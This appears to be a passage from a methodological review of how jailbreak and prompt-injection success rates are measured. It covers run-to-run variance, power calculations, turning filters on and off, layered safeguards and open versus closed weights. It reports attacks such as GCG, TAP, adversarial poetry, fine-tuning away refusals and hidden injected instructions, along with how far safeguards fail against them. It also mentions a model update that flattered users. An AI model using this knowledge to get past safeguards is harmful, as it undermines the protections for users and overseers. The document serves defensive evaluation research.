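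Pretraining a model again from the same seed doesn't reproduce its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Computations on graphics processors (GPUs) are not perfectly repeatable, and in a separate test, runs with the same seed began to differ at the first training step. After safety training, models from the reruns correlated with the original's models and with each other at 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for other runs of this recipe than to the 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run.

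Judge error could have inflated the results, because two models from one run often write nearly identical responses and a judge may make the same mistake on both. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. By the judge's labels, the difference on the same responses was 0.203. Judge error may therefore explain some of the difference, but not all of it.

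### When the safety data changes too

Chang and colleagues also replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the fine-tuning data with the same number from other public datasets. Among models trained on the new examples, pairs from the same run again had a higher correlation than pairs from different runs, by 0.178.

But when one model had the old safety data and the other had the new, even two models from the same run correlated at only 0.558. So changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts worked than changing the run did. The finding that the run matters more than the data applies only to pretraining data, and only when post-training stays the same.

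The new safety data also cut the average non-refusal rate from 49% to 25%. Runs of the same recipe usually differ by far less, so very few runs are enough to detect an effect this large. But many reported effects are only a few points.

### Whether the best attack stays the best

An attack may work best on one checkpoint because of that checkpoint's pretraining run. The most successful of the 91 templates stayed in first place in 67% of comparisons after a new round of safety training on the same base model, but in only 27% with a different pretraining run of the same recipe. Each template appeared in just 5 to 24 prompts, so narrow leads are partly noise, but larger leads also reversed.

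| Lead of one template over another on the first model | Reversed on a model from the same run | Reversed on a model from another run of the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

This is a problem for studies that develop an attack on one model and then use it to compare several, because the attack may suit the particular weaknesses of the model it was developed on.

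### How often a model breaks

Most comparisons of models ask how often jailbreaks succeed overall, not which ones succeed. The data recipe matters much more for this question. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in average non-refusal rate among the 150 models as follows, after correcting for the judge's habit of missing refusals:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
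| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

So two recipes can produce models that break on much the same prompts but at different overall rates. However, the intervals are wide, and with a second judge the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%, so it is unclear whether the recipe or the run matters more. With either judge, at least half of the variation came from differences between models with the same recipe and safety training.

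Because of this variation, comparing recipes using one model of each is often misleading. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes this way, and in 23.4% of cases the order was the reverse of the one they got using all six models of each recipe. The order was still reversed in 14.8% of cases when the recipes' averages differed by at least 2 points.

For harmless prompts, the base model accounted for 72% of the variance in non-refusal rates and the data recipe for 12%. A study that reports over-refusal alongside ASR therefore needs several runs for both.

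### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a researcher trains n_B base models for one condition and gives each of them n_P rounds of post-training with different seeds. The standard error of the condition's average is

SE = √( σ_B² / n_B + σ_P² / (n_B n_P) )

where σ_B is the standard deviation between base models and σ_P is the standard deviation between post-training seeds. Chang and colleagues estimate these at 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points. For a single model, the unrounded values give a standard error of 3.44 points, or a 95% margin of 6.7 points. An interval over their 3,212 prompts would have a margin of only about 1.2 points.

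For a difference between two conditions with equal numbers of runs, the standard error is √2 times as large. The 95% margins are:

one model per condition: 1.96 × √2 × 3.44 ≈ 9.5 points

three base models per condition, each post-trained once: 1.96 × √2 × 1.99 ≈ 5.5 points

Adding base models reduces the standard error more than adding post-training seeds does. The standard error is 2.93 points with one base model and four post-training seeds, and 2.43 points with two base models and one seed each. With one base model, no number of post-training seeds brings it below 2.7 points.

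A researcher planning an experiment can turn this around and ask how many runs would detect a given difference. Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when the difference is real, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a true difference of δ points and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning each of the two conditions, is

n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

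With σ = 3.44 and δ = 3, n is 20.6, so the study needs 21 runs per arm.

If the two conditions are different safety treatments, the researcher can apply both to the same base models, which Sellam and colleagues call a paired design. A base model that is unusually easy to jailbreak tends to raise the rate under both treatments, so its effect cancels in the difference and only the post-training variation remains. Replacing σ with σ_P = 2.1 gives n = 7.7, which rounds up to 8 pairs.

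| True difference | Separate base models: runs per arm | Shared base models: pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 3 |
| 3 points | 21 | 8 |
| 2 points | 47 | 18 |
| 1 point | 186 | 70 |

These numbers assume that the runs are independent and vary as much as Chang and colleagues' 1B models did, that the prompt list is long enough to add negligible error, and that the standard deviations are known. A researcher who has to estimate the standard deviations from the same few runs needs slightly more, about 22 runs per arm or 10 pairs for a 3-point difference.

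The figures 2.7, 2.1 and 3.44 in the calculation above all come from rates that have not been corrected for judge error, on which the shares are 51%, 31% and 18%. The shares of 49%, 32% and 19% describe corrected rates, so it would be a mistake to take 32% off the square of the 3.44-point standard error. The correction roughly halves the rates, from an average of 52.8% to 27.8%, so a 3-point difference in the table is a true difference of about 1.6 points.

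### What pairing can and cannot remove

The figure of 8 pairs rests on one further assumption, that a treatment changes every base model's rate by the same amount. If the effect itself varies between base models with a standard deviation of σ_I, the variance of the difference within a pair is

2σ_P² + σ_I²

Chang and colleagues' second safety dataset gives reason to expect such variation. It lowered the average non-refusal rate by about 24, 16 and 14 points on three data recipes. A smaller effect would probably vary less, but if σ_I were 3 points, detecting an average effect of 3 points would take 16 pairs instead of 8. The pairs should also come from different base models, because repeating both treatments on one base model shows only how that model responds.

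Models of different sizes can't start from the same base model, so a study of parameter count can't use pairing and needs separate pretraining runs for each size. Pythia and Qwen2.5 have only one released run per size, so a gap of a few points between neighbouring sizes could easily be due to chance.

The analysis of a paired experiment should treat each pair as one observation. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) does this for refusal rates with five training seeds. If d̄ is the average of the five paired differences and s is their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

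d̄ ± 2.776 × s / √5

The multiplier is 2.776 instead of 1.96 because five differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With three differences, it would be 4.303.

A researcher can account for chance in both the runs and the prompts by resampling both when computing a confidence interval, a method called the bootstrap. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to compare two training methods over five seeds. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws a set of seeds and then a separate set of prompts for each seed. This probably makes the interval too narrow, because prompts that are hard for one run are usually hard for the others too, and separate draws let errors from the choice of prompts cancel across seeds. Sellam and colleagues' version avoids this problem by drawing one set of prompts per round and using it for every seed.

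### Larger models and longer post-training

Nobody has repeated the 150-model experiment with larger models, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7B models that differed only in their random starting weights. On 12 of 14 tests of ability, the standard deviation between runs was below 1 point. They note that the standard deviation was generally well below the 95% margin of error from sampling questions.

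That comparison makes the runs look more alike than they are, because it sets one standard deviation against a margin of about two standard errors. Dividing the margins by 1.96 gives one standard error, and the standard deviation between runs is larger than that on 5 of the 14 tests. Still, the 7B runs were more alike than Chang and colleagues' estimates for jailbreaks would suggest. The reason may be the models' size, or, since none of the ten had safety training, it may be that ability scores vary less than refusal rates. Size is probably not the only influence on how much ability scores vary between runs, because *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between runs of 1.3B models on some tests but fairly stable results on others.

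*Safety for Whom?* (2026) provides some direct evidence about safety in a larger model, though only for fine-tuning. It trained Qwen3 8B with two seeds under each of three recipes. At matching points in training, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by up to 2.3 points, and over-refusal on one benchmark differed by up to 8 points. Two seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but differences this large could hide a modest treatment effect or be mistaken for one.

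More post-training could also make runs diverge. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six branches of one partly trained model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about a point of each other on refusal. They then ended up very different after identical further training, both with preference optimisation and with reinforcement learning. Separate pretraining runs might likewise diverge only in later stages, and Chang and colleagues could have missed this because they stopped before reinforcement learning. Heavier safety training might instead make runs more alike. A developer with a different pipeline should measure its own variation before relying on the numbers above.

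The main obstacle is cost. At 1B parameters, pretraining one model took Chang and colleagues about 745 hours of computing on an H200 GPU, and post-training took about 30. From these figures, the cost of detecting a 3-point difference between two safety treatments would be:

| Design | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| 21 new base models per arm | about 32,600 |
| 8 new base models, each given both treatments | about 6,400 |
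| 8 existing base models, each given both treatments | about 480 |

Many academic groups could run the last design, and DataDecide's 75 base models are already public. Training 7B models takes far more compute. Chang and colleagues estimate that each of Madaan and colleagues' runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100, an older GPU. Two arms of 21 such runs would take 630,000 GPU-hours before any safety training.

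Researchers have proposed substitutes that take less compute than repeated pretraining. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6B model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different data. The average scores of the three resulting models had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

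For jailbreaks, both substitutes probably underestimate the variation between runs, because the models they compare share most of a pretraining run. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models were nearly interchangeable only when they shared a run. A researcher who can do only one large run per condition would do better to repeat the whole experiment with small models, use the variation between those repeats as a rough guide, and limit any firm claim to the checkpoints tested.

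## Switching system-level filters on and off around the same weights

System-level filters are the easiest of the four factors to test because a researcher can turn them off without changing the model's weights. The researcher can then run the same prompts through the same model with the filter on and with it off. Changing parameter count or safety training requires training another model, which will also differ from the first by chance.

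Let Y(w, f) be the ASR of a system with weights w, where f is 1 with the filter on and 0 with it off. The effect of the filter is

E[Y(w, 1)] − E[Y(w, 0)]

with the weights the same in both terms. The answer applies only to those weights, because a filter has little left to do around a model that already refuses nearly everything.

### Four outcomes for each attack

For each attack, the researcher needs to know whether the model refuses and whether the filter blocks. A live service can't show both, since a blocked prompt may never reach the model. The researcher can get both by running the model with the filter off, saving every response, and then applying the filter to the saved prompts and responses. Reusing saved responses also avoids differences between repeated runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 identical prompts with sampling randomness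 turned off, and 6.3% of the responses still changed. This method works only for filters that block, not for safeguards that rewrite the prompt.

In a hypothetical test of 100 attacks, suppose that every attack the model doesn't refuse succeeds.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Model complies | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

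Across 100 attacks, ASR is 30% without the filter and 15% with it. The filter blocks 80 attacks, but the model would have refused 65 of them anyway, so only 15 of the 80 blocks (19%) stopped an attack that would have succeeded. A company could truthfully advertise that its filter blocks 80% of attacks, although it lowers ASR by only 15 percentage points.

The live service's logs would make the filter look even better. They would show 80 blocks by the filter and 5 refusals by the model, so the filter would seem to provide 94% of the protection. The 65 attacks that either component would have stopped are credited to whichever one acts first. Experiments that vary several factors also have this problem.

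Comparing the two conditions prompt by prompt is especially precise here. A filter that only blocks can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse, so the effect is just the share of attacks that it changes, here 15%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 7 points

With a different set of 100 attacks in each condition, it would be about 11 points.

Harmless prompts need the same comparison. If the model refuses 3 of 100 harmless prompts and the filter blocks 8, including 2 of those 3, switching on the filter raises refusals from 3% to 9%.

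### One filter with three different shares

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many of a system's refusals came from its filter. They put WildGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, in front of two open models, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B. They disguised harmful requests in two ways and ran 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise. WildGuard's blocks always used the same fixed message, so exact matching could count them. A judge then counted the model's own refusals among the prompts that WildGuard had passed. The filter's share is

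blocks / (blocks + model refusals)

| What the filter received | Blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful request | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The filter, models and source of requests were the same throughout. The shares differ because of what the filter received.

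In the first case, the request reached the model through a part of the input that WildGuard doesn't cover. To check whether WildGuard had instead misclassified the request, Zhang and colleagues sent harmless requests the same way, using a third model. WildGuard blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones, as expected if it never received the content. A different filter that covered the whole input blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests.

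The refusal rate of the whole system can hide this difference. On InternVL3, the system with the full-coverage filter refused 100 of 100 requests, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. A system whose filter never received the request still refused 91, and the filter produced none of them.

The third case cannot happen in a deployed system. The tester gave WildGuard the plain request from the benchmark, while the model received the disguised version. ASR was 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when WildGuard received what the attacker had sent. This mistake is easy to make because one widely used benchmark stores both versions side by side without marking which is which. Zhang and colleagues audited that benchmark and the code of four other projects and found no published result that this mistake had inflated. A researcher should still log the exact text that the filter receives.

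Measuring a filter's effect on ASR requires a run without the filter, because its share of refusals can include attacks that would have failed anyway. When WildGuard received the attack as sent, ASR fell by 9 to 20 points. In one combination, WildGuard blocked 28 attacks but ASR fell only from 57% to 48%, so about a third of its blocks stopped an attack that would have succeeded. In the other three, the proportion was roughly half to two-thirds.

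### Why layers add less than their rates suggest

Companies often use several safeguards at once. If one lets through 20% of attacks and another lets through 10%, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect 2% to pass both. That is correct only if the two fail independently. For two layers facing the same attacks, with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

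where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The model's own refusals can count as a layer. In the hypothetical test above, the model fails on 30% of attacks and the filter on 20%, so multiplying gives 6%. The true figure is 15%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak. For each safeguard, they ran an automated search three times for prompts that would jailbreak the model on 100 harmful requests, adapting the search to the safeguard where they had the resources. They also tested a fixed attack string that they hadn't adapted to the model or any safeguard.

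| Safeguard | ASR, automated search | ASR, fixed string | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 32% | 8% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 13% | 39% |
| Classifier on the model's early layers | 75% | 32% | 15% |
| Test for unusual tokens | 74% | 32% | 8% |
| Classifier on the model's middle layers | 73% | 29% | 26% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 0% | 8% |
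| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 5% | 20% |
| Guard model (a separate 8B classifier) | 3% | 0% | 26% |

The 95% interval for the undefended model is 69% to 79%, and the rates for five of the six safeguards other than the guard model fall inside it. Two are slightly above 74%, but this doesn't mean those safeguards helped the attacker, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked on the undefended model and so had more time to succeed.

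Only the guard model made a large difference, and that result depends on the attack. A second attack, in which another model rewrites its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

The automated judge, a safety-trained model, declined to assess 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second judge found 167 of them harmful. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered ASR by 7 to 9 points for every condition except the guard model, which had no such cases under the automated search. ASR without safeguards would have fallen from 74% to about 66% while the guard model's stayed at 3%, making the guard model seem less useful than it was.

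Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards in combination. With the six safeguards other than the guard model all switched on, ASR was 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Multiplying their individual ASRs would have predicted 14%.

The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests mainly because some harmful requests are easier to get Vicuna to answer than others, whichever safeguard is used. After adjusting for how often each request succeeded without any safeguard, the average correlation between safeguards' failures fell from 0.59 to 0.17. No pair of safeguards failed together measurably more often than two separate attacks succeeded together on the model without safeguards.

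A more careful prediction also came out too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the requests on which the attacks against all six safeguards had succeeded separately, which gave 47%. Much of the gap between that and 57% may be luck in the search. Two runs against the bare model have a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula above both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of requests, although a single run succeeds on 74%. Requiring several lucky searches therefore makes a system look safer than it is, even if it has no safeguards at all. Only an attack on the assembled system avoids this.

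Combining safeguards can also make a system refuse many more harmless requests. With all seven safeguards on, the ASR was 2%, which is not distinguishable from the 3% with the guard model alone. But the system refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 26% with the guard model alone. These included 23 requests that the system had not refused with any single safeguard on.

### Filters tested against older attacks

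In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters with seven models, using ten published attacks, 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless prompts on similar topics. Five filters checked both prompts and responses, and the sixth, GradSafe, checked only prompts. They concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. But a filter that flags everything would also detect every attack, and a test on plain prompts shows that one of the six flagged everything.

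| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

Results from the better filters still support a weaker version of the conclusion. The TAP attack succeeded on Mistral 7B 98% of the time without a filter, and LlamaGuard missed both the prompt and the response in only 8% of cases.

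This 8% is a "pass rate", not an ASR. It covers all harmful prompts, including those on which the attack failed anyway. If a is the ASR without the filter and q is the pass rate, the ASR with the filter lies between

max(0, a + q − 1) and min(a, q)

For TAP on Mistral, this gives a narrow range of 6% to 8%. Another attack, on GPT-4o, has an ASR of 71% and a pass rate of 41% for OpenAI's moderation service, so the range is 12% to 41%. The four-outcome table would give the exact figure.

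The larger limitation is that the attacks were mostly designed to defeat models, not filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text cut ASR from 32% to zero against the fixed string, but only from 74% to 72% against a search that took the filter into account. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings mainly concern attacks that don't target filters. The filters they tested would probably be less effective against new attacks than against existing ones.

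In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested its own filters by sending 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without them. The filters are classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. They reduced ASR from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. This is strong evidence that filters can provide most of a system's resistance to jailbreaks, at least against a fixed set of attacks.

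### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic offers one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable is for general use and has extra filters in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for vetted partners and has some of those filters lifted. In the cybersecurity filter, a small classifier checks the model's internal activations on all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them.

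The pair is close to an ideal commercial test of filters. Anyone with access to both could run the same attacks on each, with the same system prompt and other settings, and attribute a difference in ASR to the filters.

Anthropic sent Fable and Mythos the same harmful requests, without jailbreaks or a system prompt. Fable responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time and Mythos 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. Fable refused 0.01% of harmless requests and Mythos 0.03%. Fable's extra filters may still be useful, because the harmful requests covered 16 policy areas, many of them outside the filters' scope.

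The cybersecurity tests used actual attacks, but they compared Fable with other models rather than with Mythos. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its default filters. Fable's filters probably account for much of that gap, but its weights also differ from those of the Opus models. Running the same attacker on Mythos would separate the effect of the filters from that of the weights.

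The nearest substitute is ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability that doesn't involve jailbreaks. With its filters off, Mythos 5 fully exploited more than half of the 41 targets. On Fable, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This shows that the filters detect openly dangerous work, but not how well they work when someone disguises it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports a difference between "Mythos 5.1" and "Fable 5.1" that readers could mistake for the effect of Fable's filters. In its section on harmful requests, "Mythos 5.1" can mean the bare model and "Fable 5.1" the same model with the Claude app's system prompt. Both ran without the filters that Anthropic uses in production. The system prompt raised the rate of harmless responses from 94.67% to 99.53%.

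The same document includes a true on-and-off test, though for a different kind of attack called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that an AI agent reads during a task. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without classifiers that check this material before the model acts on it.

| Task | ASR, classifiers off | ASR, classifiers on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, standard attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
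| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% |

(The browsing test also switched on a second classifier, which checks the agent's actions.)

In both coding tests, the classifiers stopped slightly over three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded. On computer control there were only two successes in 2,800 attempts, so there was almost nothing to prevent. The classifiers can also appear to raise ASR by chance. In one coding test, Claude Sonnet 5's ASR was 0.15% with them off and 0.20% with them on, a difference of about four successes in 8,000 attempts.

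### When a blocked request goes to another model

On most interfaces, Fable's filters don't end the conversation when they flag a request. They pass it to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which may refuse or comply. A block is then not a refusal, and the system's ASR depends on two models:

ASR = (1 − b) × a₁ + b × a₂

where b is the share of requests that the filter redirects, a₁ is the ASR on requests that the main model answers, and a₂ is the ASR on those that the fallback model answers.

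In the coding test with the standard attacker, 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The attack success rate of 9.26% listed for Fable 5.1 therefore reflects almost entirely the behavior of Opus 4.8.

Fable answered only the requests that its cybersecurity filter let through, and those may have contained weaker attacks. The test therefore doesn't show that Fable's weights would have resisted every attack in it. Finding out would require sending the requests that the filter redirected to the same weights with the filter off.

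A fallback can even make a system comply more often. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 in its automated alignment test because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Those answers may do less harm, since the fallback models are less capable, but an ASR that counts only compliance would not reflect that.

Researchers therefore need to record which model wrote each response, or they may attribute a jailbreak to the wrong one. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported. If the service allows it, a tester can also turn the fallback off. Anthropic did this for one of its launch evaluations by running Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests outright.

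### Filters hidden in the unfiltered condition

The test also fails if the "filter off" condition still has a filter. A company may screen requests to its hosted models without letting customers turn the screening off. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the provider's own filter kept ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.6 near zero before they added any defence, so the tests could not measure a benefit from adding one.

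Some safeguards are also hard for users to notice. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi describes one from Fable 5's launch. In a narrow set of cases involving advanced AI development, Anthropic planned to alter prompts or steer the model's activations without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after criticism. A tester who ran into such a safeguard would have mistaken its effect for a property of the weights.

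Researchers can rule out a hidden filter by running open weights on their own hardware, although comparing a hosted copy of a model with a local one raises further problems. With closed models, an empty response may mean that the provider blocked the request, but it can also come from a technical error or a response that reached its length limit.

Many studies count empty responses as refusals. Zhang and colleagues did so to deal with filtering by providers. This is reasonable for measuring what a customer receives, but it attributes the provider's blocks to the model. Suppose that 100 attacks on a hosted model produce 50 written refusals, 20 empty responses and 30 harmful answers. Counting the empty responses as refusals suggests that the model resists 70% of attacks on its own. If the provider's filter caused all 20 empty responses, and the model would have complied with 15 of those attacks,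 the attack success rate without any filter would be 45% instead of 30%. Researchers should report empty responses as a separate outcome and show how counting them differently changes the result.

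## Separating open weights from what comes with them

Publishing a model's weights does not change them, so openness can affect resistance to jailbreaks only indirectly, for example by changing what attackers can do with the model. Open and closed models also differ because different developers make them, and those differences would remain if every developer kept its weights private.

### What an attacker gains from published weights

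Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe how publication weakens a developer's control. Three of the changes matter most for jailbreaks:

- *Filters*: anyone who runs the model can easily switch off a filter released with it.
- *Weights*: users can fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests. Thousands of open text models already exist whose makers did this, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.
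- *Patches*: the developer cannot recall copies. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option for GPT-OSS 120B, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once, while the developer of an open model can't ensure that anyone installs it.

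These three changes are mediators of openness's effect on the attack success rate (ASR), while the developer is a confounder.

Access to the weights helps even an attacker who doesn't alter them. The attacker can run gradient-based searches such as GCG and write the first words of the model's reply. An adversarial string found this way should also work on other copies of the same weights, so someone who only uses a hosted copy can benefit from another person's access. Closed models can be partly exposed too. Casper and colleagues note that several published fine-tuning attacks used fine-tuning services.

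### Two attackers and two estimands

Let Y(w, f, A) be the ASR of weights w behind filter f when the attacker can use the attacks in A. Write f = 0 for no filter, P for attacks that need only prompts, and H for the larger set available to someone who holds the weights. Compared with a closed service that runs filter f, the effect of publication is

for an attacker who only sends prompts: E[Y(w, g, P)] − E[Y(w, f, P)]

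for an attacker who holds the weights: E[Y(w, 0, H)] − E[Y(w, f, P)]

where g is the filter on whichever service hosts the open model. The weight holder's gain has two parts, the lost filter and the extra attacks:

{ E[Y(w, 0, P)] − E[Y(w, f, P)] } + { E[Y(w, 0, H)] − E[Y(w, 0, P)] }

Suppose a model has an ASR of 5% behind its developer's filter, 20% without the filter, and 95% after an attacker fine-tunes away its refusals. For an attacker who has the weights, publication raises ASR by 90 percentage points, of which 15 come from removing the filter and 75 from altering the weights. For someone who sends prompts to a host with no filter, it raises ASR by 15 points. If the host runs the developer's own filter, publication does not change ASR. A researcher could therefore conclude that open weights are far more dangerous or that openness does not matter, depending on which kind of access they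 test.

These figures apply on the day of release. If the developer later patches its own service and lowers its ASR to 2%, the gap grows by 3 points even though the open copy has not changed.

### Why two large comparisons disagree

Most published studies don't estimate either effect, because they compare open and closed models that have different weights. Two of the larger studies reach opposite conclusions.

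Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The median open model violated medical ethics in 72.8% of cases and the median closed model in 23.7%. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, disguised harmful requests as verse and sent them to 25 models. They found that closed models had no systematic advantage and that differences between providers were larger.

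| | Robotic attendant | Poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 46 open, 26 closed | 12 open, 13 closed |
| Attack | None; plain harmful instructions | 20 handwritten poems, and 1,200 requests that a model turned into verse |
| Filters | Open models ran locally and closed ones through vendors' services; filter settings not reported | Each provider's default safety settings |
| Size | Adjusted for among open models only | Not adjusted for |
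| Release date | Examined within each group | Not adjusted for |

Neither study can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the service around them. *RefusalBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about biology prompts, attributing a concentration of refusals in Anthropic's models to how the models are accessed instead of to their weights.

In the robot study, newer models were safer in both groups, but closed models had lower violation rates across the whole range of dates, so date alone doesn't explain the gap. Size might, but developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models come with too little information for reliable comparisons.

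Nakao and Takemoto's regression on 45 open models gives an idea of how much size and date could matter. An open model of average size and date has a predicted violation rate of 69.2%. Each standard deviation of size (on a log scale) lowers it by 10.5 points, and each standard deviation of release date lowers it by 13.0. For an open model two standard deviations larger and newer than average, the prediction is

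69.2 − 2 × 10.5 − 2 × 13.0 = 22.2%

which is slightly below the median for closed models. Few open models are that large and that new, so this is an extrapolation. But it shows that a gap of 49 points could arise even if openness had no effect. The open sample started at 0.6 billion parameters, and 17 of its 46 models came from the Llama family, which had an average violation rate of 80.7%.

The poetry results favour closed models more than Bisconti and colleagues suggest. The ASRs they list average 76% for open models and 49% for closed ones on the handwritten poems, and 54% and 33% on the 1,200 converted requests. As they point out, ASRs vary widely within each group, so the groups overlap, but their averages are still far apart.

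The evidence better supports their emphasis on the provider. The sample includes both open and closed models from three developers, which allows a rough comparison of ASRs within each developer.

| Developer | Open models | Closed models | Open minus closed, handwritten | Open minus closed, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | +53 points | +12 points |
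| Mistral | Mistral Large and Small | Magistral Medium | −13 | −10 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 Max | −20 | +14 |
| Average of the three | | | +7 | +5 |
| All 25 models | | | +27 | +21 |

When models are compared only with others from the same developer, the average gap shrinks to about a quarter of its size across all models, and its direction varies between developers. We would expect this if differences between developers confounded the overall comparison. But the comparison covers only three developers, their models also differ in size and date, and with only 20 handwritten poems, a single poem changes a model's ASR by 5 percentage points.

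The two studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions do. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from which models they tested, since the smallest open model in the poetry study had about 20 billion parameters.

Some studies generalize about open models from very few of them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS 120B, working as an agent, carried out 70.0% of directly harmful tasks, and cites this as evidence that open models lag behind closed ones such as GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 is also newer. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) illustrates the risk with research on the security of AI-written code. An earlier study whose open family was Llama found that closed models were narrowing the gap between working code and secure code while open models were not. With more open families in the sample, every one of them narrowed the gap.

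### Designs that hold the weights or the developer fixed

Four other designs come closer to isolating a single path.

| Design | What it isolates | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same open weights, run locally and through a host | Whatever the host adds, such as a filter | Quantization, system prompt, sampling settings, model version |
| The same open weights, with and without a filter | The loss of that filter | The closed developer's filter may be better or worse |
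| Open and closed models of one generation from one developer | No single path, but it removes the developer as a confounder | Size, training recipe, filters |
| The same weights, attacked with and without weight access | The use or alteration of the weights | The attacker's effort and the requests |

None of them measures the effect of patches. A researcher could measure it by repeating the same attacks on a developer's service every few months and comparing the results with those from an unchanged local copy.

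### One model name, several services

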